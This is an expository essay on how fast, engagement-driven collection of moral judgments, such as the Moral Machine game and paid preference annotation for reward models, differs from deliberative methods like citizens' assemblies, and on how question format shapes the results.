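# How Engagement-Driven Data Collection Shapes the Moral Judgments It Records

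## Two ways of asking people for moral judgments

Researchers who study morality and companies that train AI systems both need records of what ordinary people think is right or wrong. They mostly collect these records quickly, through online quizzes, workers paid to rate one item after another, public votes, and the thumbs-up buttons under chatbot replies. Governments and civic groups have long used a slower method, in which a few dozen or a few hundred people hear evidence and talk for days before they answer. A language model can learn from either kind of record, so it matters whether the two kinds agree and, where they don't, why.

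A self-driving car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it will kill three elderly pedestrians who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it will kill its three passengers, a child and two adults. One way to ask people what the car should do is to show them two pictures on a phone, where they tap one and move on to the next scenario within seconds. Another is to invite them to a weekend event. They read a briefing beforehand, question road-safety experts, argue with a table of strangers and fill in a questionnaire on Sunday afternoon. Verdicts collected in these two ways look identical in a spreadsheet that records only the answers.

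*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports almost 40 million decisions collected through a website that asked players to choose between two outcomes of a self-driving car crash. A weekend-long discussion of the same crash is hypothetical, but Britain did hold a public dialogue on self-driving cars. According to Stilgoe, in *A public consultation on self-driving cars has raised important and challenging questions*, the main questions were whether the technology will be safe, whether everyone will have access to it, who will be in control, and how to get there. Whom a crash should kill was not among them. The organisers' agenda may partly explain this, but a quiz with two buttons could not have produced that result, whatever its players thought.

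### The basic terms

*Engagement-driven collection* means gathering answers through a format designed to attract, hold or reward participants. The Moral Machine is a clear example. Awad and Dsouza, two of its makers, describe it in *Inside the Moral Machine* as "engineered to encourage sharing, and modeled on personality quizzes". Public votes and feedback buttons are also forms of engagement-driven collection.

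*Quick-click annotation* means labelling items one after another by a fast choice or rating, usually alone and without giving reasons. It overlaps with engagement-driven collection, but the task need not be fun; a paid worker may do it quickly because it is dull. In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a study of moral decisions about kidney allocation, participants recruited online chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, twenty times in a row. Pilot tests had suggested that attention would last for 20 to 30 pairs, and that decisions became much faster after the first three. The researchers took the speed-up as a sign that people had understood the task, but it might also mean that they had settled on a shortcut, and decision times alone can't show which.

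*Deliberation* means weighing reasons before judging. People can do this alone (*private reflection*) or in discussion with others (*group deliberation*). Because the effects may differ, *Better Together?* (2024) compared group discussions with individual interviews in its study of how novices assess AI systems in public institutions, treating the interviews as a kind of "internal deliberation". Two formats organise deliberation on a larger scale. A *deliberative poll* surveys a random sample of people before and after they are briefed, discuss the issue in moderated small groups and question experts. In a *citizens' assembly*, a group chosen by lottery learns about an issue, discusses it over several days and votes on recommendations.

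### How a click becomes a model's behaviour

*Preference data* are people's ratings of model outputs or choices between them. In the standard pipeline, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Position*, annotators compare two replies and mark the one they prefer. A separate model, the *reward model*, learns to predict those choices. It gives each reply a score r, and a common assumption is that a person prefers reply A to reply B with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))). If the scores are equal, A has a 50% chance of being preferred; if A leads by two points, it has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities fit the recorded choices. The language model then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the language model shifts towards replies that score well. The annotators' choices therefore keep influencing the language model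 after their work is done. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that the pipeline assumes that each person has a preference, that the task captures it, and that pooling the answers recovers a true signal when people disagree. A reward model that learns from choices alone also cannot distinguish a three-second choice from one that took an hour.

### What makes a judgment "considered"

The American philosopher John Rawls gave the phrase *considered judgment* an exact sense in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951). He was looking for a reasonable way to decide between competing interests, and he wanted judgments against which to test candidate principles. He began with the people. A competent judge, for Rawls, needs no more than normal intelligence, but must know the facts of the case, look for reasons on each side, stay open to changing their mind, allow for their own prejudices,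 and be able to imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. He then set seven conditions on the judgment itself:

1. The judge is safe from the foreseeable consequences of the verdict, such as punishment for deciding one way.
2. The judge does not stand to gain from it in any immediate and personal way.
3. The case is an actual conflict of interests, preferably one that ordinary life throws up and that is not especially difficult. Hypothetical cases are out.
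4. A careful inquiry into the facts comes first, and everyone concerned has a fair opportunity to put their side.
5. The judge feels certain of the verdict.
6. The verdict is stable: competent judges at other times and places decide similar cases the same way.
7. The judge does not reach it by consciously applying ethical principles.

Rawls ruled out judgments made by applying principles because he wanted to use the judgments to test principles, and a verdict derived from a principle cannot test that principle. He called the verdicts he wanted "intuitive" but added that this did not mean impulsive, since an intuitive verdict can follow a thorough inquiry.

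Neither tapping a picture on a phone nor deliberating over a weekend meets all of Rawls's conditions. The phone user has nothing to gain or fear from the choice, unlike an assembly member voting on a tax she will have to pay. But the phone user doesn't inquire into the facts or hear from anyone concerned. The car crash is hypothetical, as are the subjects of some deliberative events. *Deliberating the algorithmic future*, for example, describes a citizens' jury in Brussels on a speculative AI system that would allocate electricity during a brownout. A participant who argues for a general rule on Saturday and applies it on Sunday violates Rawls's ban on reaching judgments by applying principles. Rawls sets no minimum time and does not require group discussion.

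Later usage is looser. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) quotes James Fishkin, who introduced deliberative polling, on the "considered judgment of the public", by which he meant what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider the issue. From here on, a "considered judgment" means one that someone makes with relevant information, attention and time, and without strong pressure or a personal stake. This definition leaves open whether such judgments deserve more weight than quick ones.

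### Six differences at once

The phone quiz and the weekend differ in how long they take, who takes part, what information participants have, which answers they can give, what contact they have with others, and what they get out of it.

Anyone could use the Moral Machine, so its participants selected themselves. Organisers of a citizens' assembly instead select members at random and typically aim for a group that resembles the wider population in characteristics such as gender, education and geography (Kyi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026, *From Clicks to Consensus*). The time involved also differs, from seconds to days. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) timed 22,451 Moral Machine judgments by 1,727 American users and discarded answers that took longer than 120 seconds, because the user could have stopped and come back later.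 The citizens' jury in RSA's *Democratising decisions about technology* met for four days.

Information and contact vary in less obvious ways. Moral Machine players could open a written description of each outcome or rely on the pictures alone. They decided alone, but after thirteen dilemmas the site showed them a summary comparing their choices with the average of other users, which they could share with others (Awad and colleagues describe the design in their supplement).

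Both fast and slow methods can restrict the answers people may give. The Moral Machine used a *forced choice*, a question that offers only the competing options, with no way to answer "neither", "equal" or "unsure". Revel and Pénigaud describe ordinary polls as collecting "instinctive" opinions on constrained options and deliberative polls as collecting "reflective" opinions on equally constrained options. In this respect, a deliberative poll is more like a telephone survey than a citizens' assembly, whose members draft their own recommendations.

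The table gives typical cases. Individual projects depart from them, especially on pay.

| Format | Who takes part | Time | Information | Answer options | Contact with others | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viral game | Anyone who finds the link | Usually seconds per question | A picture, perhaps a short text | Often two, forced | None while answering; sharing afterwards | Fun, a personal result |
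| Paid annotation | Recruited workers | Seconds to minutes per item | Instructions and the item | A choice or a rating scale | Usually none | Pay |
| Public vote on chatbot answers | Self-selected users | Up to the voter | The answers themselves | A favourite, sometimes a tie | Usually none | Use of the chatbots, curiosity |
| Opinion survey | A sample meant to match the population | Minutes in all | The wording of the question | Fixed, often with "don't know" | At most an interviewer | Little or nothing |
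| Deliberative poll | A random sample | Often a weekend | Briefing and experts | Fixed, the same before and after | Moderated small groups | Often a payment; a hearing |
| Citizens' assembly | A group drawn by lottery | Several days | Extended learning, experts | Open: members draft proposals | Long discussion, then a vote | Often a payment; some influence on policy |

Nobody can use the approach in the bottom row for every question. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* notes that polls cover few judgments, allow no discussion and can be sensitive to wording, while assemblies and deliberative polls take a lot of time.

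### Why a raw difference proves little

Suppose 75% of quiz players would have the car swerve and only 55% of assembly members would. Several things besides careful thought could have contributed to the 20-point difference. The assembly members were different people from the quiz players, knew more about braking systems, could propose a rule that the quiz never offered, and sat opposite someone whose mother is 80.

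The table also has too few formats to separate the effects of the six features, however the data are analyzed. With only two settings per feature, there would be 64 possible formats, and the table has six. Even if the effects simply added up, with no interactions, an analyst would have to estimate seven unknowns (six effects and a baseline) from six averages.

In one case, the way of asking changed the result. The Moral Machine data suggested that people want self-driving cars to sacrifice, for example, the old before the young and the poor before the rich. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, ran several studies with a revised question format and argued that this apparent preference for inequality came from the original "trolley-type" set-up. If someone had instead compared the Moral Machine with a citizens' assembly and found the assembly more egalitarian,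 they would probably have attributed the difference to deliberation rather than to the question format.

Comparing fast and slow answers within a single format is no safer. Kim and colleagues fitted a model that estimated each user's chance of choosing to swerve in each dilemma, and measured how clear-cut the dilemma was by how far that chance was from 50%. Users answered the clear-cut dilemmas faster, so slow answers come disproportionately from hard cases. If slow verdicts look different, the difficulty of the cases alone may explain it.

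An experiment could show whether thinking changes moral judgments by randomly assigning people to conditions that differ only in the chance to think. A deliberative poll asks the same people the same questions twice, so neither the sample nor the wording can explain a change in their answers. But participants get information, time and discussion together between the two surveys, so the poll cannot isolate the effect of thinking.

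### Verdicts, stability and reasons

"Does the format change moral judgments?" is at least three questions, because the format could affect the average verdict, whether that verdict stays the same when someone asks again, or the reasons behind it.

The average is the easiest to measure and the easiest to over-interpret. If 100 people split 60 to 40, and 25 people then switch in each direction over the next month, the split is still 60 to 40 even though half the group has changed their minds. Real preference data shows this kind of instability too. Ghafouri and colleagues found an annotator who rated the same bland reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions, on a 100-point scale. They class that as a *non-attitude*, an answer given by someone who has no settled opinion on the question. A *constructed preference*, by contrast, is one the person forms while answering, so it carries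 some information but can be influenced by wording, order and context.

Click data mostly leaves out people's reasons. Awad and colleagues note that their users could weigh all nine factors in the game or follow a simple rule, such as never letting the car change course. In the opening crash, a player who believes that cars should never swerve and a player who believes that people who cross against the signal should bear the risk will tap the same picture. If the signal were green, they might choose different pictures. A model that has to extend human verdicts to new cases needs to capture the reason behind each choice, which a single tap doesn't record. Rawls's considered judgments don't record it either. His judge states a preference in view of the facts, and the principles come later, from whoever tries to account for a large number of such judgments. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026)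 raises the same problem for the public, contrasting "opaque choices by crowdworkers" with written principles that people can read and argue over.

Discussion can change which judgments people make without changing how steady those judgments are or how well people can explain them, and vice versa. A weekend of discussion might leave opinion split 60 to 40 while making people steadier in their judgments and better able to explain them. It might also shift the average judgment by ten points because one participant was charming.

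### Two meanings of "deliberative alignment"

The phrase *deliberative alignment* has two largely unrelated uses in AI. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* introduced a training method under that name in December 2024. Developers start with a model trained to be helpful, without safety data. They show it written safety rules alongside a prompt and have it reason about the rules before answering. They then delete the rules from the record, so that a model trained on these examples has to learn both the rules and how to reason from them. Reinforcement learning follows, using a reward model that has access to the rules. The model deliberates over rules that the company supplies, and the method needs no human-labelled answers. Researchers still use the name in this sense, for instance in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026).

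The other use of "deliberative alignment" refers to people deliberating publicly to decide how models should behave. Confusingly, OpenAI has been involved in this too. Its grant programme for democratic inputs, the subject of OpenAI's *Collective Alignment* event, picked 10 teams out of nearly 1,000 applicants to test democratic methods of deciding the rules for AI systems. The OpenAI forum page for the event lists Andrew Konya, co-founder of the dialogue platform Remesh, as working on "deliberative alignment for AI and institutions". *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) uses the phrase for a closely related idea, AI that supports public deliberation and respects values such as equal voice and reasoned justification even when users would rather hear that they are right. Other work does something similar without using the phrase; *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024)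 uses "alignment with public input".

A company could combine the two by having an assembly draft the rules and then training a model to reason over them. OpenAI's method covers only the second step, since it takes the rules as given. Here, "deliberation" means public discussion of what the rules should be.

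## The Moral Machine and the case for asking millions through a game

The Moral Machine went online on 23 June 2016 as a companion survey to a research paper about self-driving cars. It crashed half an hour later because far more people visited than its makers expected. It collected 40 million decisions in about 18 months, and researchers have since shown its pictures to people under time pressure and compared language models' verdicts with its results. Much of the debate about the game concerns an option it did not offer. It is a good test case for engagement-driven collection because its makers documented the design closely and its critics ran their own experiments.

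### Thirteen crashes and a result page

Each of the thirteen dilemmas in a session pairs a picture of a car staying on course with one of it swerving, and each picture shows a group of one to five characters who will die. The characters come from a cast of 20 that includes a baby in a stroller, a pregnant woman, a doctor, a homeless person, a criminal, a dog and a cat. In the main game, a skull marks every victim as certain to die. Awad and colleagues also drew icons for injury and for an unknown fate, but used them only in a separate mode where visitors could design their own dilemmas. The player can't slow the car or have the outcome chosen at random.

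The Moral Machine is a randomised experiment presented as a cartoon game. Twelve of the thirteen dilemmas in a session test six contrasts, with two dilemmas for each: humans against pets, more lives against fewer, younger against older, women against men, fit against large, and high social status against low. The software randomly chooses which group will die if the car stays on course, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. These three choices bring the number of factors to nine and the number of possible dilemmas to about 26 million. The thirteenth dilemma is a completely random mixture. The site also swaps the left and right pictures at random and plays a short animation between dilemmas so that players can clear their heads.

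At the end, players see a summary they can share. It shows the characters they spared and sacrificed most often, and its sliders show how much weight they gave each of the nine factors.

Awad and Dsouza report that sharing took the site to the front page of Reddit twice in October 2016. Later surges came from news coverage and from fans of livestreamers and YouTubers who filmed themselves playing. The game also did well on Japanese Twitter and the Russian network VK. In the comments, the two makers found many players trying to turn their choices into rules, such as minimising harm or making the passengers bear the risk. Others wanted to know why the car couldn't just stop. YouTubers grew more uneasy as they played, because each new crash conflicted with the rules they had worked out for earlier ones. Philosophers do something similar when they test a principle against cases, so a viral game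 evidently doesn't rule out reflection, although the site recorded only players' clicks and not their reasoning.

### What scale was supposed to buy

Awad and colleagues wanted to know how people weigh competing considerations when deciding whom a car should spare. For example, the choice might be between children crossing against the signal and a larger number of old people in the car. Combining a dozen such considerations produces millions of scenarios, too many for an ordinary sample. The researchers also wanted to compare countries, which multiplies the number of participants needed. They argue that recruiting nationally representative samples in hundreds of countries would be extremely difficult, and that running a nine-factor experiment on each sample would be close to impossible. If people play a game for fun and share it with their friends, researchers don't have to recruit each participant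 themselves.

The game's reach produced new findings. Awad and colleagues compared 130 countries with at least 100 respondents each and found three broad clusters. Players in an "Eastern" cluster, which includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, gave much less priority to the young than players elsewhere did. A "Southern" cluster, largely Latin American, showed an unusually strong preference for women and a weaker one for humans over pets. Players from countries with a stronger rule of law were less inclined to spare pedestrians who crossed illegally. The more a country differed culturally from the United States on an established international survey, the more its players' choices differed from American ones (a correlation of 0.49). Mostly random clicking would not produce this pattern, so it is decent evidence that the game measured something real.

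The worldwide averages could have been estimated with much less data. For the preference for the young, Awad and colleagues report a standard error, the likely size of the random error in an estimate, of 0.0008. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so a hundredth of the data would have given about 0.008, which is still very small compared with the effect of 0.49. The large sample was more useful for comparing countries and weighing many factors at once. It does not reduce errors that all players' answers share, such as those caused by the way the game presents the question.

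*Why We Should Crowdsource AI Ethics (and How to Do So Responsibly)*, written by the Moral Machine's makers for Behavioral Scientist, describes a "modest yet valuable" role for the data: it may inform policymakers, but engineers should not simply code the public's preferences into cars. Its example is the German expert commission that drew up the first official guidelines for such crashes. The commission recommended programming cars to reduce the number of injuries, but also prohibited offsetting victims against one another. The makers think these two recommendations conflict, and that public opinion could serve as a tiebreaker. It could also warn officials of public objections. The commission ruled out any distinction by age, whereas players strongly favoured children, so a government that follows the commission should be ready to explain its decision when a car sacrifices a child.

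This answers the charge of mob rule, but the numbers still have to be accurate. An official preparing for a backlash needs to know whether the public wants cars to put children first or only picks children when the other choice is old people.

In *The Immoral Machine* (2019), the moral philosopher John Harris rejects the whole project. He objects to treating the players' preferences as public morality, and describes them as given "instantly and thoughtlessly, as if playing a computer game". In *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (2024), Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair reply that leaving such questions to experts does not avoid the problem, because research has found that the order and wording of cases also sway professional philosophers' intuitions. They argue that if lay opinion has any role, the design of the study is crucial.

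### Reading an AMCE

The main results are nine numbers, one for each factor. Each is an *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which measures how much one feature changes the chance that players choose an option, averaged over all the other features. For age, the AMCE is the share of dilemmas between a younger and an older group in which players spared the younger group, minus the share in which they spared the older one. Because the software shuffled the other features, their effects should roughly cancel out.

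The AMCE for sparing the young is 0.49. Players had to spare exactly one group, so the two shares add up to 100%, and a gap of 49 points means they spared the younger group about 74.5% of the time and the older group about 25.5%. The AMCE for inaction is 0.06, which means players kept the car on course in about 53% of dilemmas and made it swerve in 47%. The table shows the same conversion for all nine factors, using the AMCEs that Paulo and colleagues list.

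| Preference | AMCE | Approximate split |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.58 | 79 to 21 |
| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | 75.5 to 24.5 |
| Young over old | 0.49 | 74.5 to 25.5 |
| Legal over illegal crossers | 0.35 | 67.5 to 32.5 |
| High over low social status | 0.35 | 67.5 to 32.5 |
| Fit over large | 0.16 | 58 to 42 |
| Women over men | 0.12 | 56 to 44 |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | 55 to 45 |
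| Staying on course over swerving | 0.06 | 53 to 47 |

Very different publics can produce the same AMCE. If every player spares the young three times out of four, the AMCE is about 0.49. Now suppose that 49 players in 100 always spare the young, while the other 51, a slight majority, think age irrelevant and decide by the traffic light or the number of victims. Those 51 will spare the younger group about half the time, since age is unrelated to the things they care about, and the AMCE is again 0.49. Each session includes only two age dilemmas, so it is hard to tell from one player's choices which kind of player they are.

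The calculation also assumes what statisticians call no carryover, meaning that players would answer a dilemma the same way whatever dilemmas came before it. Awad and colleagues tested this by estimating the nine effects separately for dilemmas at each position from first to thirteenth, and the estimates were very similar. They also repeated the analysis using only each player's first complete session, since players might change their behaviour after seeing their results compared with other players'. The effects were about the same size, so seeing that comparison can't account for them. Neither test can detect changes that cancel out, like those of the YouTubers who kept revising their rules in different directions. And a player's very first dilemma was already part of a game, so comparing it with the thirteenth can't show how the game itself affected the answers.

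An AMCE also depends on which scenarios the researchers choose to show. Apart from the random thirteenth dilemma, the gender scenarios always set women against men and the age scenarios always set younger against older. Late in the project, the researchers added a small number of scenarios with similar groups on both sides but left them out of the main results. They expected that including these scenarios with equal weight would halve five of the nine effects. When two groups of the same age face each other, age can't influence the choice, and each group survives half the time. Averaging that 50% with the younger group's 74.5% in the original scenarios gives about 62% for the younger group and 38% for the older. The AMCE then falls from 0.49 to about 0.25, even though people's preferences haven't changed.

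The ranking would change too. The preference for humans over pets would fall to about 0.29, while the preference for legal crossers would rise above its present 0.35 and overtake the preferences for humans and for the young. Awad and colleagues reasonably say that including such scenarios would make comparisons among the nine factors unfair. But they also present the preferences for humans, for more lives and for the young as possible building blocks of machine ethics because these are the strongest, and two of the three rank that high partly because of which scenarios the game showed.

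### Who played

About 70% of the self-selected players were male, and most had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. Awad and colleagues concede that policymakers shouldn't treat the data as definitive, but argue that the sample resembles the tech-savvy people likely to buy self-driving cars first. That resemblance matters less because the cars can also hit people who don't own them.

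They also checked how much the imbalance mattered. Among the 492,921 players who filled in an optional survey, no split by age, sex, income, education, politics or religion reversed any of the nine preferences. When they reweighted the American players' answers to match census data on age, sex, income and education, only the preference for pedestrians changed noticeably.

The study's supplement acknowledges that reweighting assumes players resemble non-players of the same age, sex, income and education. A 60-year-old woman who found the game through a livestream may not think like her neighbour who has never watched one. The missing answers also affect who stays in the sample. Someone who thinks it wrong to choose between an athlete and a fat man can close the page, so the data will contain only people who were willing to choose.

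### Adding a third answer

Bigman and Gray tested what happens when people are offered the missing answer. For their Study 1, they recruited about 3,000 people in the United States and Britain, in samples meant to resemble the two populations. They excluded 647 people who failed attention checks, which left 2,352. Participants read general questions about how to program self-driving cars, each about a single factor. The study had no pictures or result page. Half of the participants, chosen at random, had two options, such as killing men to save women or killing women to save men. The other half could also choose to treat the lives of men and women equally.

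When participants had only two options, 87.7% chose to save women, but when equal treatment was offered as a third option, 97.9% chose it. On age, Paulo and colleagues report that 96.1% of the two-option group saved children over elderly people, while in the three-option group 77.3% wanted equal treatment and 22.2% put children first.

Both results can be true at once. Suppose that, in a group of 100 people, 98 want cars to ignore gender and two want cars to save women. If equal treatment isn't an option, the 98 have to break a tie. Perhaps out of politeness or habit, 86 of them choose to save women, while 12 choose to save men. Together with the two who wanted it all along, 88 people have chosen to save women. A researcher who sees only these answers will report an overwhelming majority for a policy that two people support. Bigman and Gray make the same point about race, which the game left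 out. If players had to choose between black and white victims, their combined choices might well show a racial bias, but it wouldn't follow that they want racist cars on the road.

The example fits Bigman and Gray's own two-option survey better than it fits the Moral Machine. Their survey found preferences in the same direction as the game's but of very different sizes, although they say the results closely matched. Their participants saved women 87.7% of the time, whereas an AMCE of 0.12 implies that players did so only about 56% of the time. One likely reason is that the survey gave people only gender to base their choice on. A player who thought gender irrelevant could usually decide by the traffic light or the car's course instead. If the 98 egalitarians in the example had done that, they would have saved women about half the time, and the AMCE would have been 0.02.

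Two further studies, both with Americans recruited online, addressed possible objections. The equal option in Study 1 didn't mention killing, so people might have chosen it because it sounded kinder. In Study 2, with 843 participants, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but on lawfulness 53.1% preferred to spare people who were obeying the law. In Study 3, 993 participants chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One considered only the structure of the situation, such as how many people would die and whether the car would have to swerve. The other also considered personal features such as age, gender and status. The first car was chosen by 89.9% of participants. They had to choose one, since they couldn't ban both cars, but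 this choice included the option missing from the game, a car that ignored personal features.

### The makers' reply

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues answered in the same volume of *Nature* with *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*. They agreed that a study's method of measuring preferences can affect its results. They pointed out that players who thought cars should ignore age could have ignored it themselves, and that if millions had done so, age would have ranked last of the nine factors. But they granted that no player could explicitly say that cars should ignore age. Without such statements, an AMCE near zero could mean that everyone objects to using a factor, that nobody cares about it, or that half the players always favour one side and half the other.

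Their main complaint was about the wording of Study 1, in which the first two options mentioned killing and the third mentioned only equal treatment. They said it would be just as accurate to describe the third option as having the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", and that fewer people would then choose it. They noted that under the more neutral wording of Study 2, support for the equality option fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions. On the age question, it fell from 77.3% to 61.1%.

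The two studies drew on different groups of people, so wording may not explain the whole drop. But one result in Study 1 suggests that the word "equally" itself influenced many answers. Asked whether cars should save more lives or fewer, 39.7% of participants chose to treat both groups equally. If that means giving each group the same chance, the car will often kill five people when it could have killed one. It seems unlikely that two in five people want this, and the figure fell to 17.9% under the Study 2 wording, so some participants in Study 1 had probably picked the answer that sounded fairest.

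The makers also had unpublished data from nine sliders, which players could adjust after the thirteen dilemmas if they agreed to help explain their decisions. One slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and the middle meant that cars should treat the two alike. At least one slider was moved by 585,531 people, over 99% of those who saw the page. Their settings also showed strong preferences for humans, for more lives, for the young and for legal crossers. On gender, fitness, pedestrians and inaction, where players' choices in the game had shown weak preferences, the most common setting was equality. Social status was the exception. Players' choices had favoured executives over homeless people by 0.35, as much as they had favoured legal over illegal crossers, yet the most common slider setting was equal treatment.

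The sliders didn't start in the middle, though. The site set each one to an estimate of that player's preference, based on the thirteen choices they had just made. Paulo and colleagues suggest that players may have been reluctant to contradict themselves. If so, a slider left near its starting point isn't much of an independent check on the clicks. A player whose clicks had favoured children could confirm a strong preference by leaving the age slider where it was or nudging it a little. Where the clicks had shown only a weak preference, the slider probably started near the middle. Reluctance to contradict themselves can't explain the status result, the only one that went against the makers, because players moved that slider away from its starting point.

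Awad and colleagues interpret the status gap as an implicit bias that people reveal in their choices but would be unhappy to see cars act on. Alternatively, many players may have had no view about executives and homeless people until the game showed them one of each and gave them little else to choose by. The slider data can't settle which explanation is right.

### What "equally" leaves open

Five years later, Bigman helped revise the idea of an equality option. In *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue that "equal" treatment is ambiguous and that *impartiality* is the better concept. They call a decision impartial if the personal characteristics of the potential victims have no influence on it. Suppose a car will kill a woman if it stays on course and a man if it swerves. Impartiality rules out choosing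 by gender but doesn't determine what the car should do, so it has to be combined with a decision rule. The car could choose at random, alternate between hitting women and hitting men from one crash to the next, or always stay on course.

These rules are all impartial, but they lead to different people dying, and not all of them treat people equally. If the car always stays on course, the woman dies because she happens to be in front of it. Her gender played no part in the decision, but she didn't have the same chance of surviving as the man. Some cases need a combination of rules. In one of the paper's examples, a car is about to hit a mother and her child, and it can save one of them by swerving left or right. Staying on course is impartial but kills both. Under a rule to save as many lives as possible, the car should swerve, but either direction satisfies the rule, so the direction can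 be chosen at random.

To find out which rules people prefer, Paulo and colleagues gave 102 participants nine dilemmas about age, gender or status. Each offered two partial options and one impartial rule. Participants chose the impartial rule 68% of the time. They chose it more often when the rule was to stay on course (76%) than when it was random choice (67%) or alternation (61%). Their choices varied even more with the subject of the dilemma. They chose impartiality in 90% of the gender dilemmas and 74% of the status dilemmas, but only 41% of the age dilemmas.

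The figure for age is well below Bigman and Gray's 77.3% and 61.1%. The comparison is rough because the sample is small and the three studies had different participants. Still, support for ignoring age fell as the option became more specific, from treating people equally, to ignoring their personal features, to a rule that spells out whom the car will hit. For gender, large majorities chose the impartial option in all three studies. It seems that most people don't want cars to favor women over men, and that their answers about age depend heavily on how researchers describe the alternative.

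The Moral Machine's own figures look less extreme in this light. The game would have produced an AMCE of 0.12 for women if 12% of players always saved women and the rest ignored gender, and an AMCE of 0.49 for the young if 49% always saved the young and the rest ignored age. In the 2025 study, about 10% of answers in the gender dilemmas favored one group, as did about 59% in the age dilemmas. The match is loose and may be partly luck, but it suggests that an AMCE may measure how many people have a preference, and that it was misleading to read it as the strength of a preference the public shares.

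### A choice and a policy

Abby Everett Jaques thinks a third button would not have fixed the Moral Machine, because the game asks what to do in a single crash and treats the answer as a rule for all cars. An algorithm, she writes in *Why the moral machine is a monster*, "isn't a person, it's a policy", and people should judge a policy by the world it would create. If every car swerved away from children and towards the old, she argues, children could safely run around in a supermarket car park, but it would be deadly for old people, who would lose access to public space. If cars always avoided pedestrians in the road, even by driving onto the pavement, it would make sense for everyone to walk in the road. A rule that sacrifices jaywalkers amounts to a death penalty for jaywalking.

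The car park example is exaggerated, since a rule for cars whose brakes have failed would rarely apply and would not stop old people from shopping. Her general point still holds, because a choice that looks harmless in one crash can add up to a pattern of advantage and disadvantage, which a player who sees one crash at a time cannot see. Thinking about policy also allows for remedies that the game excludes, such as guardrails, better crossings and clearer sightlines.

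Bigman and Gray's results partly support this argument. Study 3 asked which car to allow on the road, which is close to the question Jaques wants people to answer, and nine in ten rejected the car that takes personal features into account. But Study 1 also asked about policy, in questions about how to program cars in general, and 87.7% still chose to save women when given two options. Asking about a rule instead of a single crash doesn't help much if people can choose only between bad rules. People thinking about policy also still have to break ties. Jaques suggests that the right rule may be to leave it to chance in the hard cases that remain after all the guardrails are up, but in the 2025 study that rule was less popular than staying on course.

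### The buttons or the game?

Harris blamed the game-like manner of answering, while Bigman and Gray blamed the options. There is much better evidence about the options. In Study 1, two groups from the same samples answered the same plain survey, and the only planned difference was that one group had a third option. A large majority of the group without it chose to save women, compared with at most 2.1% of the group that had it. So a forced choice can produce a lopsided majority without a viral game or an audience. The sliders offer weaker evidence from inside the game. Players who had just clicked through thirteen dilemmas on the same site mostly withdrew their preference for high-status people once they could answer "neither".

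None of this shows that the game or the speed of play had no effect. Nobody in the dispute gave a random half of the players a dull version of the site, or made them wait a minute before answering. The gap between 56% for women in the game and 87.7% in the two-option survey could reflect playfulness, speed, pictures, a different public or, most plausibly, the presence of other factors to choose by, since all of these changed together.

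Designers have since begun to offer more answers. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025), a study of group reasoning with an AI teammate, added a rule that treats all lives equally to a dilemma based on the Moral Machine, and calls this current best practice. It also equates equal treatment with choosing at random, which is only one of the rules Paulo and colleagues distinguish. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) collected human choices on moral dilemmas with the two original options, and separately with a compromise and a reframed alternative added. Each added option has its own wording, and the age results show how much wording can matter.

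Jaques does not object to the Moral Machine being fun. She ends her essay by asking whether someone could make an equally clickable game about the rules themselves, and says she is working on it.

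## Quick-click annotation: what the labels contain and what models learn from them

Bigman and Gray added a third answer to the Moral Machine's question. This fixes the question only if people know which answer they want, and since the 1960s survey researchers have doubted that they do. There is more reason to doubt it of the workers who label data for AI systems. An annotator may rate dozens of chatbot replies in one sitting, on subjects she has never thought about, and she must score each one before moving on.

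### Answers without opinions

In *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964), the political scientist Philip Converse studied people who had answered the same political questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. Many had switched sides, but so evenly in both directions that the totals barely changed. Answers four years apart matched about as well as answers two years apart. If people had been slowly changing their minds, the answers four years apart should have matched less well.

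Converse proposed that some people have a fixed opinion and the rest have none and pick a side at random each time they are asked. If 40 out of 100 people have fixed opinions and 60 pick at random, 70 will repeat their original answer after two years (the 40, plus half of the 60), and 70 will also repeat it after four years. If everyone had a real opinion and 30% switched sides in each two-year period, 70 would match their original answer after two years but only 58 after four.

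Non-attitudes are answers people give at random because they have no real opinion. The annotator who couldn't settle on a score for a chatbot's "Hello" probably had no real opinion about how to score greetings. But a statistical model in which people have real opinions and random error blurs their answers later turned out to fit such data better. Some of the people Converse thought were answering at random may have had a view but not known which answer matched it.

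Other annotators could form a view but don't make the effort. In 1991 the psychologist Jon Krosnick described this as *satisficing*, or doing just enough to produce an acceptable answer. For example, an annotator comparing two long replies to someone who wonders whether to report a colleague's petty theft might read only the opening lines of each and choose the longer one. Krosnick expected satisficing to be more common when questions are hard and people are tired or unmotivated, and a long queue of moral questions at a flat fee per item creates all these conditions.

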